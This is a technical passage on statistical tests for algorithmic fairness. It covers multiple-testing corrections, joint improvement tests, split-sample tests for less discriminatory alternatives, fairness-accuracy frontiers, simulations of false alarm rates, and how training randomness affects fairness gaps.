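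Sture Holm's method, published in 1979, gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The analyst sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/k, the second with α/(k − 1), and so on, up to α for the last. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects only the hypotheses before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds at the 5% level are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's method rejects the first two hypotheses, while Bonferroni rejects only the first.

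The thresholds can rise because of a counting argument. Suppose k₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the analyst reaches the first of these, every hypothesis already rejected was false, so at least k₀ remain and the threshold is at most α/k₀. The probability that any of k₀ valid p-values falls that low is at most k₀ × α/k₀ = α, however the metrics are correlated. With 50 metrics, the method needs at least 999 shuffles, because the first threshold is 0.001 and a Monte Carlo p-value cannot be that low with fewer.

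Holm's method allows for the worst possible correlation between metrics, but fairness metrics are often strongly correlated, and a permutation test can use their actual correlation. After each shuffle, the analyst recomputes every metric on the same shuffled data, divides each by its standard error and records only the largest absolute value. A metric is significant if its absolute value on the unshuffled data, divided by its standard error in the same way, exceeds 95% of these maxima. For ten unrelated metrics the cut-off is about 2.80 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.81. For ten copies of one metric it is 1.96, as for a single test. Without the division, the noisiest metric, usually one from a small group, would supply most of the maxima.

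The largest-statistic test is exact if the shuffled quantities are jointly exchangeable across all the metrics. Identifying which metrics differ also requires that real differences in some metrics do not change the joint behaviour of the others. Studentising corrects for each metric's spread but not for the correlations between metrics, so Holm's method is safer when the groups have very different distributions, provided the separate p-values are valid.

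### Claiming that everything improved

A joint claim, such as that an algorithm is both fairer and no less accurate, needs no correction for multiple testing. The analyst tests each part of the claim separately at level α and makes the claim only if every test rejects its null hypothesis. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The joint null hypothesis is that at least one part of the claim is false. If a part is false, the analyst can make the claim only if the test of that part wrongly rejects, which happens with probability at most α. Requiring the other tests to reject as well can only lower the probability of a false claim. The joint p-value is therefore the largest of the separate p-values.

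In the earlier 100-case example, model A was more accurate than model B and had a smaller gap. The paired randomisation test gives one-sided p-values of 470/16,384, or 0.029, for accuracy and 11/256, or 0.043, for the signed gap. The joint p-value is 0.043, so the analyst can claim both improvements at the 5% level. Holm's method would allow neither claim, because the smaller p-value is above 0.025. Holm's method is stricter here, even though improving on both metrics implies improving on at least one, because it lets the analyst report whichever metric did well. The joint test permits only a single claim, which the analyst chose before seeing the data.

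A joint test can have less power than the individual tests it combines. If each of three tests has 80% power and their results are independent, all three reject only 51% of the time. Depending on how the tests are correlated, the joint power could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If they are independent, reaching 80% joint power requires about 93% power for each test, which takes roughly 56% more test cases.

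The test can also be very conservative. If the new model exactly ties with the old one on three independent metrics, the probability of a false claim is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. But relaxing the thresholds would not be safe, because a new model may be far better on two metrics and exactly tied on the third. The first two tests then almost always reject, so the joint false alarm rate is that of the third test, 5%.

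### Searching for a better model

These tests compare two given models. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts with only the model in use and tests whether any permissible alternative would be both fairer and sufficiently accurate. This matters because US discrimination cases can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The paper applies the test to a hospital's system for selecting patients.

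They require improvements on three measures: accuracy in group 1, accuracy in group 2 and the absolute size of the fairness gap. "Accuracy" can be the share of correct decisions, but also another goal, such as profit per customer. The gap can use the same measure or a different one, such as the false positive rate. The analyst sets a margin for each measure, and a new model counts as an improvement if

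- Acc_new(1) > (1 + Δ₁) × Acc_old(1)
- Acc_new(2) > (1 + Δ₂) × Acc_old(2)
- |Gap_new| < (1 − Δ_F) × |Gap_old|

Suppose the old model has an accuracy of 80% in group 1 and 75% in group 2, and a fairness gap of 10 points. With Δ₁ = Δ₂ = −0.02 and Δ_F = 0.5, the new model's accuracy must fall by less than 2% of its old value in each group, so it must stay above 78.4% and 73.5%, and the gap must be less than half its old size, or below 5 points. If all three margins are zero, the new model must improve on every measure, by any amount.

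The analyst also specifies which models are permissible. A hospital programme may have a limited number of places, for example, or a lender may require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The null hypothesis is that no permissible model meets all three conditions. The test has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Run a learning algorithm on the training half to find a promising candidate.
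3. On the test half, test the three conditions for that candidate and keep the largest p-value.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new splits until there are K p-values.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median p-value is below α/2.

The analyst did not use the test half to choose the candidate, so they can treat the candidate as fixed when testing it on that half. Auerbach and colleagues call the learning algorithm in step 2 a selection rule. It can be anything from an ordinary regression to an optimiser that searches for the smallest gap at a given accuracy.

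Step 3 uses the bootstrap. For accuracy in one group, the statistic is

T = Acc_new − (1 + Δ) × Acc_old.

The analyst draws bootstrap samples from the test half, keeping both models' decisions for each person together, and recomputes the statistic T on each sample to get T*. The differences T* − T show how much T varies by chance, and the p-value is the share of them at least as large as T. The fairness test works the same way with |Gap_new| − (1 − Δ_F) × |Gap_old|, where negative values are evidence of improvement. The printed formula for these p-values mistakenly compares T itself with differences multiplied by the square root of the test-set size, so a program that followed it literally would return p-values much too close to 0.5. The paper's rejection rule scales both sides correctly.

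The threshold of α/2 in step 5 comes from Markov's inequality. If the null hypothesis is true, each split gives a p-value below α/2 with probability at most α/2, so the expected share of splits with such a p-value is also at most α/2. The median is below α/2 only if this share is at least one half, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α. This bound holds however strongly the splits are correlated, which matters because they all reuse the same people.

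### Assumptions and guarantees

Auerbach and colleagues proved that the false alarm rate is at most α in large samples, no matter which learning algorithm proposes the candidates. The proof requires that the cases are independent draws from one population and that three further conditions hold.

First, the old model's gap must not be zero. A model with no gap leaves nothing to reduce, and the condition also protects the bootstrap, which can fail for an absolute value near zero. If the null hypothesis is true because the candidate is not accurate enough, the accuracy test prevents a false alarm, so errors in the fairness test do no harm. If it is true because the candidate's gap is too large, that gap is at least (1 − Δ_F) times the old model's, which is safely above zero as long as Δ_F is below 1.

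The second condition is that the measures are bounded and vary smoothly with any estimated quantities they depend on. In practice, a rate's denominator must not come close to zero, as it might in a group with very few positive cases. The third condition rules out measures with almost no variance and candidates whose results are almost perfectly correlated with the old model's. A learning algorithm that returned ever closer copies of the old model would break this condition. Near-identical models also caused cross-validation to fail for two similar Lassos.

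The test is consistent if its power approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. For this, the learning algorithm must also have a property that Auerbach and colleagues call improvement convergence. Whenever a permissible improvement exists, the performance of the algorithm's candidates must converge to that of one such improvement. The proof also requires the candidates' gaps to stay above some positive value, because the problem with absolute values near zero returns when a candidate is perfectly fair. In their simulations, power dipped slightly near perfect fairness with 100 or 200 test cases but not with 400.

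### Why one split is not enough

A single split would also give a valid test, and it could use the full level α instead of α/2. But its p-value can change a lot from split to split, so an analyst who wants a rejection could keep splitting until they get one. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5% level would be 14% with three attempts and 40% with ten.

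Auerbach and colleagues model this as a game. A policymaker chooses either a single split or the median of K splits. An analyst who wants to reject the null hypothesis, even if it is true, can secretly repeat the chosen procedure at a cost and report only the best result. They prove that the median is harder to manipulate when K is large enough, provided that a second attempt at the single split would be worth its cost to the analyst. With many splits, the median hardly depends on which splits were drawn, so repeating the procedure gives nearly the same answer.

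How large K must be depends on the correlation between splits. For independent p-values, they give the condition

K > −2 ln α / (1 − α)²,

which is 6.6 at the 5% level, so seven splits are enough. Under independence, the chance that at least four of seven p-values fall below 0.025 is only about 1 in 78,000. The proof treats its bound as if it held for any number of repetitions, which it does not. An analyst who ran the seven-split procedure 10,000 times would get at least one false rejection about 12% of the time. That takes 70,000 splits, though, and three single splits would already do better, so the practical advantage survives unless repeating the median procedure is extraordinarily cheap.

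Real splits share data, so their p-values are positively correlated and the figure of seven isn't guaranteed to hold in general. The game also covers only one kind of manipulation. An analyst can still try several learning algorithms, margins or definitions of fairness and report the most favourable result, and repeated splitting doesn't correct for this multiple testing.

### Why swaps do not test a margin

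Auerbach and colleagues chose the bootstrap because it avoids deriving a new standard error for every measure. Another reason not to use paired swaps for their test is that swapping predictions simulates data in which the two models do not differ. When the margin allows the new model to be 2% less accurate, the hardest case for the test is a model exactly 2% less accurate, whose predictions are not exchangeable with the old model's.

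Suppose both models are right on 80% of 2,000 people in a group and disagree on 10% of them. A swapping test of whether the new model is more accurate gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.5, which is no evidence of a gain, because the two accuracies are equal. To test whether the new model is less than 2% worse, we use the difference 0.80 − 0.98 × 0.80, or 1.6 points. Its standard error is 0.7 points, so the p-value is 0.011, which is good evidence against a loss of 2%.

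An analyst could instead score each person as the new model's result minus 0.98 times the old model's, then randomly flip the signs of these scores. When the new model's average result is exactly 0.98 times the old model's, the scores average zero but are not symmetric around zero, so the test is only approximate. Flipping the signs is also no longer the same as swapping the models' predictions.

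Swaps work better when the accuracy margins are zero. If the new model is no more accurate than the old one, then when only one of them is right about a case, it is at least as likely to be the old model as the new one. The one-sided exact McNemar test therefore keeps its false alarm rate at or below α in each group. This holds only if the models were fixed before the analyst saw the test cases.

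The absolute gap remains a difficulty even with a margin of zero. Suppose the auditor knows that the old model favours group 1, so its signed gap is positive. The new model then has a smaller absolute gap only if

Gap_old − Gap_new > 0 and Gap_old + Gap_new > 0.

The second condition rules out a new model that favours group 2 by at least as much. In large samples, swaps can approximately test the first condition, but they cannot test the second because they leave the sum of the gaps unchanged. Component paired randomisation tests are therefore enough when the margins are zero and there is convincing evidence that the two gaps do not have opposite signs. Otherwise, the analyst needs the bootstrap or a large-sample formula for the sum.

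In the 100-case example, the p-value of 0.043 covered only the first condition. The gaps add up to 40 points, with a standard error of about 26, which gives a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.065. This approximation is crude because one group has only ten positive cases. It is still the largest of the p-values, so the claim that model A is both more accurate and closer to equal treatment is narrowly not significant at the 5% level.

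### What a failure to reject means

A rejection is informative even when the search is crude. If an ordinary regression finds a model that is fairer and accurate enough on fresh data, then such a model exists, whether or not a better search would have found a larger improvement. The rejection does not show that any particular model is a suitable replacement, because each split may have produced a different candidate. Auerbach and colleagues suggest running the learning algorithm on all the data to obtain a single model, but this leaves no unused cases to test it on.

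A failure to reject has at least three possible explanations: no permissible improvement exists, the learning algorithm did not find one, or it found one but the test half was too small to confirm it. The last is quite likely when one group is small, because testing on half the data raises every standard error by about 41% compared with testing on all of it, and the joint test requires three rejections. A company therefore can't use a non-significant result as proof that its model's gap is unavoidable.

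Improvement convergence removes the ambiguity only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Trying another learning algorithm may help in practice, but the auditor has to choose the algorithms in advance and correct for the number of attempts. A safer approach is to compare several algorithms within the training half and evaluate only the best candidate on the test half.

### Estimating the whole frontier

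Another approach is to estimate the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any model could achieve, then check whether the current model is among them. Liang, Lu and colleagues developed the theory in *Algorithm Design* (2026). Each possible model gives a pair of error rates, one for each group. One pair dominates another if neither group's error rate is higher, the difference between the two rates is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

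The frontier can include models that are worse for both groups than some alternative. This happens when the inputs are "group-skewed", which roughly means that the same group has the lower error under both the model that is best for group 1 and the model that is best for group 2. In that case, the only way to narrow the gap further may be to raise both groups' errors. Liang and colleagues show that doing so is justified only when the inputs are group-skewed and the person choosing the model values a smaller gap enough. Such a change would never pass a test that requires both groups' accuracy to improve.

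Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, showed how to estimate the frontier from a sample. Their method relies on the set of achievable error pairs being convex, which it is because choosing between two models at random for each person can achieve any pair on the straight line between theirs. A convex set is fully described by its outermost point in every direction, and each direction corresponds to a set of weights on the two groups' errors. For given weights, the best model makes whichever decision has the lower expected weighted loss for each combination of features. The analyst can therefore calculate the frontier from estimates of these losses, without searching through models one by one.

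To test the current model, Liu and Molinari compare the set of achievable error pairs with the set of all pairs that would be at least as good as the current model's on every criterion. If the current model is on the frontier, the two sets touch only at their edges and a straight line can separate them, which is impossible if a better model exists because the sets then overlap. The test statistic measures how far the estimated sets are from being separable, and a large value is evidence that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The same estimates can be used to measure the distance from the current model to the fairest point on the frontier, and to test whether excluding group membership from the inputs makes every point on the frontier worse. A 2025 revision added a debiased machine-learning estimator, which limits how much errors in the estimated losses affect the result.

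This removes the dependence on one learning algorithm's search, but Auerbach and colleagues point out that the frontier method covers all possible models and cannot easily handle limits on how many people a model selects, or a rule that scores must rise with some input. A rejection might therefore rest on a model that the organisation could not use. Liu and Molinari's version also measures fairness and accuracy with the same loss, whereas the split-sample test allows two different measures. A failure to reject does not prove that the current model is on the frontier, since the sample may be too small.

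Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, allow separate measures and address a problem that affects most of the tests described so far. A bank observes repayment only for applicants who received a loan, so its test set leaves out everyone it rejected. If the bank's decisions depended only on recorded features, and every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan, the analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. Without those assumptions, the data are compatible with many frontiers. When accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates, Liu and colleagues can still sometimes show that the current model is not on any of them. They construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the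 missing outcomes were.

An organisation that knows a better model is possible still has to fit one to limited data. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) studied how far a single linear model for two groups falls short of its target when it is fitted to a sample. The target model minimises a weighted sum of the two groups' errors, with weight λ on one and 1 − λ on the other. Fitting to a sample always raises the expected weighted sum, but it can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. A company may therefore end up with a different balance between the groups from the one it chose, even if it used the best available estimator.

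Some of this shortfall comes from noise in the outcomes. If the organisation also has to estimate how features vary within each group, this adds a second error that grows with the difference between the groups' true relationships. The second error affects how many people to sample from each group. When the groups are similar, or their feature distributions are already known, it is better to sample more from groups that have a larger weight and more variable features. When the groups are very different and those distributions are unknown, Fallah and colleagues recommend more equal sample sizes, even if the organisation gives one group's errors much more weight. Their bound on the shortfall covers every λ at once and shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it requires about four times as many people from both groups.

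## Simulations in which the truth is known

Measuring a test's false alarm rate requires many data sets in which the null hypothesis is true. Real data can't provide them because any two real systems probably differ at least slightly, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. That paper found more power in a paired z-test than in a paired permutation test, but the extra power is no advantage if the z-test also produces more false alarms.

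In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data and so knows the true gap. To measure the false alarm rate, they generate thousands of data sets with no gap, run the test on each and count the rejections. Repeating this with a real gap measures power. If the true rejection rate is 5%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 data sets and 0.7 points with 1,000. A test that does well in one simulated design can still fail in another.

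### FairTest's flaw

DiCiccio and colleagues simulated the mistake they had found in FairTest's shuffling test for a correlation between a protected attribute and a model's error. They drew 2,000 values of an attribute x, a rough stand-in for rescaled age, evenly between almost zero and 1. To get each error, they divided a draw from a standard normal distribution by x². Positive and negative errors are equally likely at every x, so the true correlation is zero, but the errors are far larger when x is small.

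They repeated this 10,000 times, with 1,000 permutations each time. At a nominal 5% level, FairTest's unstudentised test rejected 75.08% of the time, and their studentised version 4.28%.

The smallest of 2,000 such values is typically about 0.0005, where the errors have a standard deviation of 4 million, compared with 1 at x = 1. One or two enormous errors therefore dominate the correlation. Before shuffling, they always belong to people at the edge of the range of x, which pushes the correlation about as far from zero as a single error can. A shuffle usually moves them towards the middle, where they have less influence, so the original correlation looks extreme even though its sign is random. The 75% shows how badly the test can fail, but few models have errors that vary this much.

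FairTest's shuffle can also test independence, a stronger claim than zero correlation. To check this use, DiCiccio and colleagues made x equal to 1 plus an exponential variable and kept the same formula for the errors. The size of the errors still depends on x, so independence is false and a good test should reject often. FairTest's version rejected only 0.99% of the time and the studentised version 5.01%. Neither had useful power, since a test that ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would do as well.

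In this design the largest errors fall near x = 1, fairly close to the average of 2, and people with extreme values of x have tiny errors. The original correlation therefore has only about 79% of the spread of the shuffled ones, which predicts a rejection rate of about 1.3%. Studentising corrects the spread, but a correlation still can't detect errors whose size changes with x while their average stays the same. The correlation between x and the absolute error would be a better statistic here.

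### False negative rates and the bootstrap

DiCiccio and colleagues also simulated the earlier example with 200 people in each group, about 160 positive cases in one and 40 in the other, and no true gap in false negative rates. Over 10,000 data sets, the false alarm rates at the 5% level were:

| Method | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Shuffling all group labels, plain gap | 12.16% |
| Shuffling all group labels, studentised gap | 4.86% |
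| Basic bootstrap, plain gap | 10.78% |

They conclude that a permutation test is preferable to a bootstrap. But they compared a studentised permutation test with one of the simplest bootstraps, so a better bootstrap might narrow the difference.

The smaller set of positive cases has about 40 people and four misses. If chance leaves only one miss, the bootstrap samples mostly contain between zero and three, so the estimated rate can rise a long way but can't fall below zero. A percentile interval, which takes the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates, keeps this long tail on the upper side, where the true rate lies. The basic bootstrap reflects the interval around the original estimate, which moves the long tail to the lower side, so the percentile version should do better here. Neither version works when there are no misses, because every bootstrap sample of that group then has none either.

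Studentising alone isn't enough, because comparing the studentised gap with a normal distribution gives a false alarm rate of about 8% when there are exactly 160 and 40 positive cases. About 70% of these false alarms come from test sets with at most one miss among the 40 cases. Comparing the same statistic with its shuffled values lowers the rate to 4.86%, so some of the improvement comes from the shuffling.

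Other simulations measure coverage, the share of data sets in which an interval contains the true value. For a 95% interval, coverage of 90% corresponds to a false alarm rate of 10%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated single rates such as recall and found that percentile intervals were among the least accurate, especially with few cases and high rates. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling made them more accurate. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared percentile intervals with the BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skew. BCa had higher coverage in all 99 combinations of 11 metrics and nine sample sizes.

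No type of interval is best in every setting. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested a double bootstrap, which resamples each bootstrap sample again. In linear regression, it raised coverage from 89–94% to as much as 97%. In logistic regression, the ordinary bootstrap was accurate, but the double bootstrap had coverage of only 90–93%. In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022), only one of three intervals, a t-interval, had coverage close to the intended rate when samples were small and there was little unfairness.

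None of these simulations repeats the design with 200 people per group. A better bootstrap would probably bring the 10.78% much closer to 5%, but the analyst would have to know which version suits the metric. For a single error rate, the choice hardly matters because shuffling within each outcome is exact.

### The area between two ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

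ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₀(t)| dt,

where ROCₐ(t) is the true positive rate in group a at the cut-off that gives a false positive rate of t. Researchers in education often use it because it can reveal differences at particular cut-offs that cancel out in the AUC.

ABROCA can't be negative, so chance always pushes it above zero. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) simulated groups with equal AUCs and found a median ABROCA of 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. An ABROCA of 0.08 could therefore be due to chance alone in a small study but a clear sign of unequal performance in a large one.

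*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) looked for a standard distribution to set a test's cut-off. Normal, t, F and Weibull distributions all failed to fit the simulated ABROCA values, so the paper used a group permutation test, which builds the null distribution by shuffling the group labels and recomputing ABROCA each time. Its p-value omits the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator.

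With 1,000 test cases divided equally between the groups, power reached 80% only when the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, power was well below 80% even with 2,000 cases. Imbalance reduced power further. If either the groups or the outcomes were split 90/10, power to detect a difference of 0.1 was still low with 2,000 cases. When both are split 90/10, the smaller group in a test set of that size has about 200 people, of whom only about 20 have the rarer outcome.

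Borchers's simulations measure power, but they don't measure the false alarm rate when groups have the same ROC curve but different scores or outcome rates. This matters because shuffling can give ABROCA the wrong spread in such groups, as it does for a plain difference in AUC.

### Small intersecting groups

An audit that groups people by race, age and sex together soon produces groups with only a few people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests to compare a group's selection rate with everyone else's. If there are at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people both inside and outside the group, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test. This test starts from a flat prior, under which every combination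 of rates is equally plausible, updates it with the data, and rejects equal rates if the central 95% of the resulting distribution for the gap excludes zero.

One group in their census data had only two people, and the model selected neither. The Wald interval for the gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which looks like strong evidence of a disadvantage. The interval is this narrow because the formula gives a selection rate of zero a standard error of zero. The bootstrap gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488, which more sensibly leaves the question open.

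Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of people overall, the smallest group in which Ferrara and colleagues' test can detect a disadvantage has 35 members, all of them rejected. This is reasonable, because if the group faced the same 90% risk as everyone else, all 35 would be rejected about 2.5% of the time.

They describe the Bayesian intervals as calibrated for any sample size, but they checked the method on real data sets and did not simulate its false alarm rate. Suppose a group of ten belongs to a large population in which the model rejects 30% of people. The test finds a disadvantage if the model rejects at least six of the ten and an advantage if it rejects none. If the group's true rejection rate is also 30%, these results have probabilities of 4.7% and 2.8%, so the false alarm rate is about 7.6%. The Bayesian test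 avoids the Wald test's worst errors, but it does not guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

### When the statistic limits the power

A permutation test can have the right false alarm rate and still miss obvious differences. In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) simulated a model that scores essays from 1 to 4 and looked for groups in which it performed worse. Each data set recorded five yes-or-no characteristics, at most one of which affected the model's errors. Debelak compared a permutation test with a fluctuation test, which orders cases by a characteristic and checks whether the running total of the errors drifts too far from zero.

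When there was no true difference, the permutation test rejected the null hypothesis in 3.2% to 5.4% of data sets and the fluctuation test in 2.0% to 4.6%. With 500 essays and a shift of 0.2 points in one group's scores, the permutation test had 9.0% power and the fluctuation test had 93.5%.

Most of this difference comes from what each test measures. The permutation test compared average squared errors, which rise by only 0.04 when the errors shift by 0.2. The fluctuation test used signed errors, which change by the full 0.2. A rough calculation for a simple comparison of means, allowing for the five characteristics, gives about 10% power with squared errors and 97% with signed errors. A permutation test on signed errors would probably have done about as well as the fluctuation test.

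The fluctuation test also had less power when the groups were unequal in size. With a shift of 0.25 and 500 essays in total, its power was 99.9% with equal groups, 90.8% when the smaller group was 20% of the sample, and 31.5% when it was 10%.

*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) compares a permutation test with a test based on how far the data would have to move to make the model fair. The permutation test had slightly more power in small samples, but it raised more false alarms and took 36 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 for the other test. A test at the 5% level is allowed a false alarm rate of 5%, and one that stays below it usually loses some power, so fewer false alarms are not automatically better.

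### Judging pairs of people

Checking equalised odds usually requires the true outcome for every test case. When outcomes depend on human judgement, it may be easier to say which of two people is better qualified than to label each one. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) proved in *Comparative Separation* that such comparisons can also be used to test equalised odds for a yes-or-no classifier. For pairs with different outcomes, they check whether the model ranks the two people correctly, then compare how often it does so across combinations of groups.

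The standard version needs one test for the gap in true positive rates and one for the gap in false positive rates, and the version with pairs also needs two tests. In both cases, Xi and colleagues reject if either test is significant at the 5% level, which gives a joint false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Their simulated rates, from 10,000 repetitions, were between 9.60% and 9.77%.

They then simulated power for three unfair classifiers:

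| True positive rate gap, false positive rate gap (points) | 1,000 labelled people | 2,000 judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −8 | 48% | 50% |
| 8, −8 | 79% | 73% |
| −5, 10 | 79% | 82% |

Power was similar when there were twice as many pairs as labelled people, because in half of all random pairs both members have the same outcome, which provides no information. That ratio applies when positive and negative outcomes are about equally common. If only 10% of outcomes are positive, 82% of random pairs are uninformative.

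The high false alarm rate also inflates the power figures. Testing each gap at the 2.5% level would keep the joint false alarm rate just below 5%, but with 1,000 people, power for the classifier with two 8-point gaps would fall from 78% to about 66%.

### Two models on the same cases

Each of these fairness simulations tests a single model. Simulations that compare two models on fairness are rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Auerbach and colleagues simulated the fairness part of their bootstrap test 5,000 times, but generated the fairness measures directly instead of fitting models.

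Ceross and Zhu provide the most detailed comparison. They simulated audits of an updated model and the original on the same cases over ten reporting periods, and estimated the average change in the absolute gap. An audit reached a conclusion only if the whole 95% interval showed an increase of more than 0.5 points, a reduction of more than 0.5 points, or a change smaller than that. One setting covered 2,000 audits of true positive rates, with 1,250 people per period:

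| | Percentile bootstrap | Basic bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |

Both methods used the same bootstrap samples, and their intervals had the same width but different positions. The basic bootstrap reached many more correct conclusions, but about one in ten of its conclusions was wrong, and 13 of the 43 errors were findings of a reduction in unfairness that had not happened.

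The ranking reversed in the earlier example, where the original model has no gap, the updated model has a gap of 5 points, and the estimated increase is too small on average. The percentile interval contained the true change in only 12% of audits and the basic interval in 69%. An interval can miss the size of a change but still get its direction right, and the percentile method correctly reported an increase in 58% of audits and the basic method in 90%. Neither method reached a wrong conclusion.

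Ceross and Zhu did not include a permutation test. Nobody seems to have published simulations of paired swaps applied to two models' fairness gaps, so support for those swaps still comes mainly from theory and calculation.

Their simulations also hold the fitted models fixed. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) instead drew new training data each time. Its intervals were about right for the fitted model's gap, but they could miss the disparity in the population the training data came from.

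### How many cases a 5-point gap requires

Suppose a model's true positive rate is 80% in the larger group and 75% in the smaller, which makes up 10% of the data, and 30% of people in each group have positive outcomes. Positive cases from the smaller group are then 3% of the test set, and those from the larger group are 27%. For 80% power at the 5% level, the total number of people needed is approximately

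N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25/0.03 + 0.80 × 0.20/0.27] / 0.05² ≈ 21,500.

| People in the test set | Positive cases in the smaller group | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 150 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 48% |
| 21,500 | 645 | 80% |

The calculation uses the same normal approximation as Xi and colleagues, whose simulated power was within about 1.2 points of the power the approximation predicted. It assumes that cases are independent, and it is unreliable for the first row, where the smaller group has only 30 positive cases.

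The smaller group accounts for over 90% of the variance. Even if the larger group were unlimited, the smaller one would need about 590 positive cases, or nearly 2,000 people. With equal groups, a total of 7,300 people would be enough, so an auditor who can choose whom to sample should take more from the smaller group. With the original unequal groups, the total required triples to about 64,000 if only 10% of people have positive outcomes.

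When two models are tested on the same people, the number of people needed to detect a difference in fairness depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose a new model raises the smaller group's true positive rate by 5 points and leaves the larger group's unchanged. Detecting the change in the gap between the groups takes about 11,400 people if the models disagree on 10% of positive cases in each group, and about 23,000 if they disagree on 20%.

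## Experiments that retrain algorithms many times

A larger test set reduces the random variation that comes from sampling test cases, but not the variation that comes from training. If an analyst retrains the same algorithm with a different random seed, or on a different split of the same data, the fairness gap can change even when accuracy barely does. Several research groups have measured this by retraining algorithms dozens or thousands of times.

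Their results are easier to judge alongside the variation that comes from the test set alone. In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty trained each model once and scored it on 800 bootstrap samples of its test set. One logistic regression predicted whether US defendants would reoffend. On 1,150 test cases, the standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points for its accuracy and 4.5 points for its gap in true positive rates. On 400 German credit records, the figures were 2.1 and 5.9 points.

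When they adjusted the first model to equalise the two rates, the variance of its absolute gap fell from 20.6 to 6.4 (in squared percentage points). Most of this fall comes from taking absolute values, not from greater stability. If a signed gap is centred on zero and has the original variance, its absolute value averages 3.6 points and has a variance of 7.5, close to the adjusted model's 3.5 and 6.4.

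Friedler and colleagues showed in 2019 that a new random split of the data can noticeably change fairness scores, according to *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023). In 2021, Amir and colleagues re-examined methods for reducing bias in models that read clinical text and found no statistically significant improvement once they allowed for randomness in training. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports that when only the random seed changed, the balanced accuracy of a language model that detects toxic comments ranged from 0.79 to 0.80, but its fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

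Qian, Pham and colleagues reported in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021) that identical training runs, even with the same seed, software and hardware, produced different neural networks, with fairness scores up to 12.6 percentage points apart. In an example from a poster by Qian, one run had a gap of 17.9% and an identical rerun had 20.4%. Only the second would count as unfair under the 20% threshold used in a US court case.

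### The order of the training examples

A neural network learns in epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. It adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples, and the program usually shuffles the examples before every epoch. The seed controls this order as well as the initial weights.

Ganesh and colleagues separated these two effects. They trained a small network on US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, keeping the split between training and test data fixed. They measured fairness by averaging the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates. Over 50 runs, this average ranged from roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, while the F-score stayed within about one point. A researcher who reported only the fairest run could therefore claim a gap of about 6 points, even though the same algorithm sometimes produced a gap of about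 9.

They then did 50 runs with the same data order but new initial weights, and 50 with the same initial weights but new orders. The gap rose and fell almost in step from epoch to epoch in the runs that shared an order, with an average correlation of 0.94 between runs, compared with 0.04 in the runs that shared initial weights. Two other prediction tasks gave similar results.

The examples a network was trained on most recently affect its fairness gap the most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 snapshots of networks from 50 training runs, all saved after accuracy had settled, and trained each one further on the same sequence of batches. The networks' fairness gaps converged within 200 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch.

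Small groups are affected most because the network is less certain about them. Women earning at least $50,000 were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income. After epoch 100, when overall accuracy had settled, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. The network's outputs for them were also the most uncertain on two separate measures. Women's true positive rate is calculated from this group alone, so changes in its predictions directly affect the fairness gap. Four groups are too few to prove that size is the cause, though, and high-earning women may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

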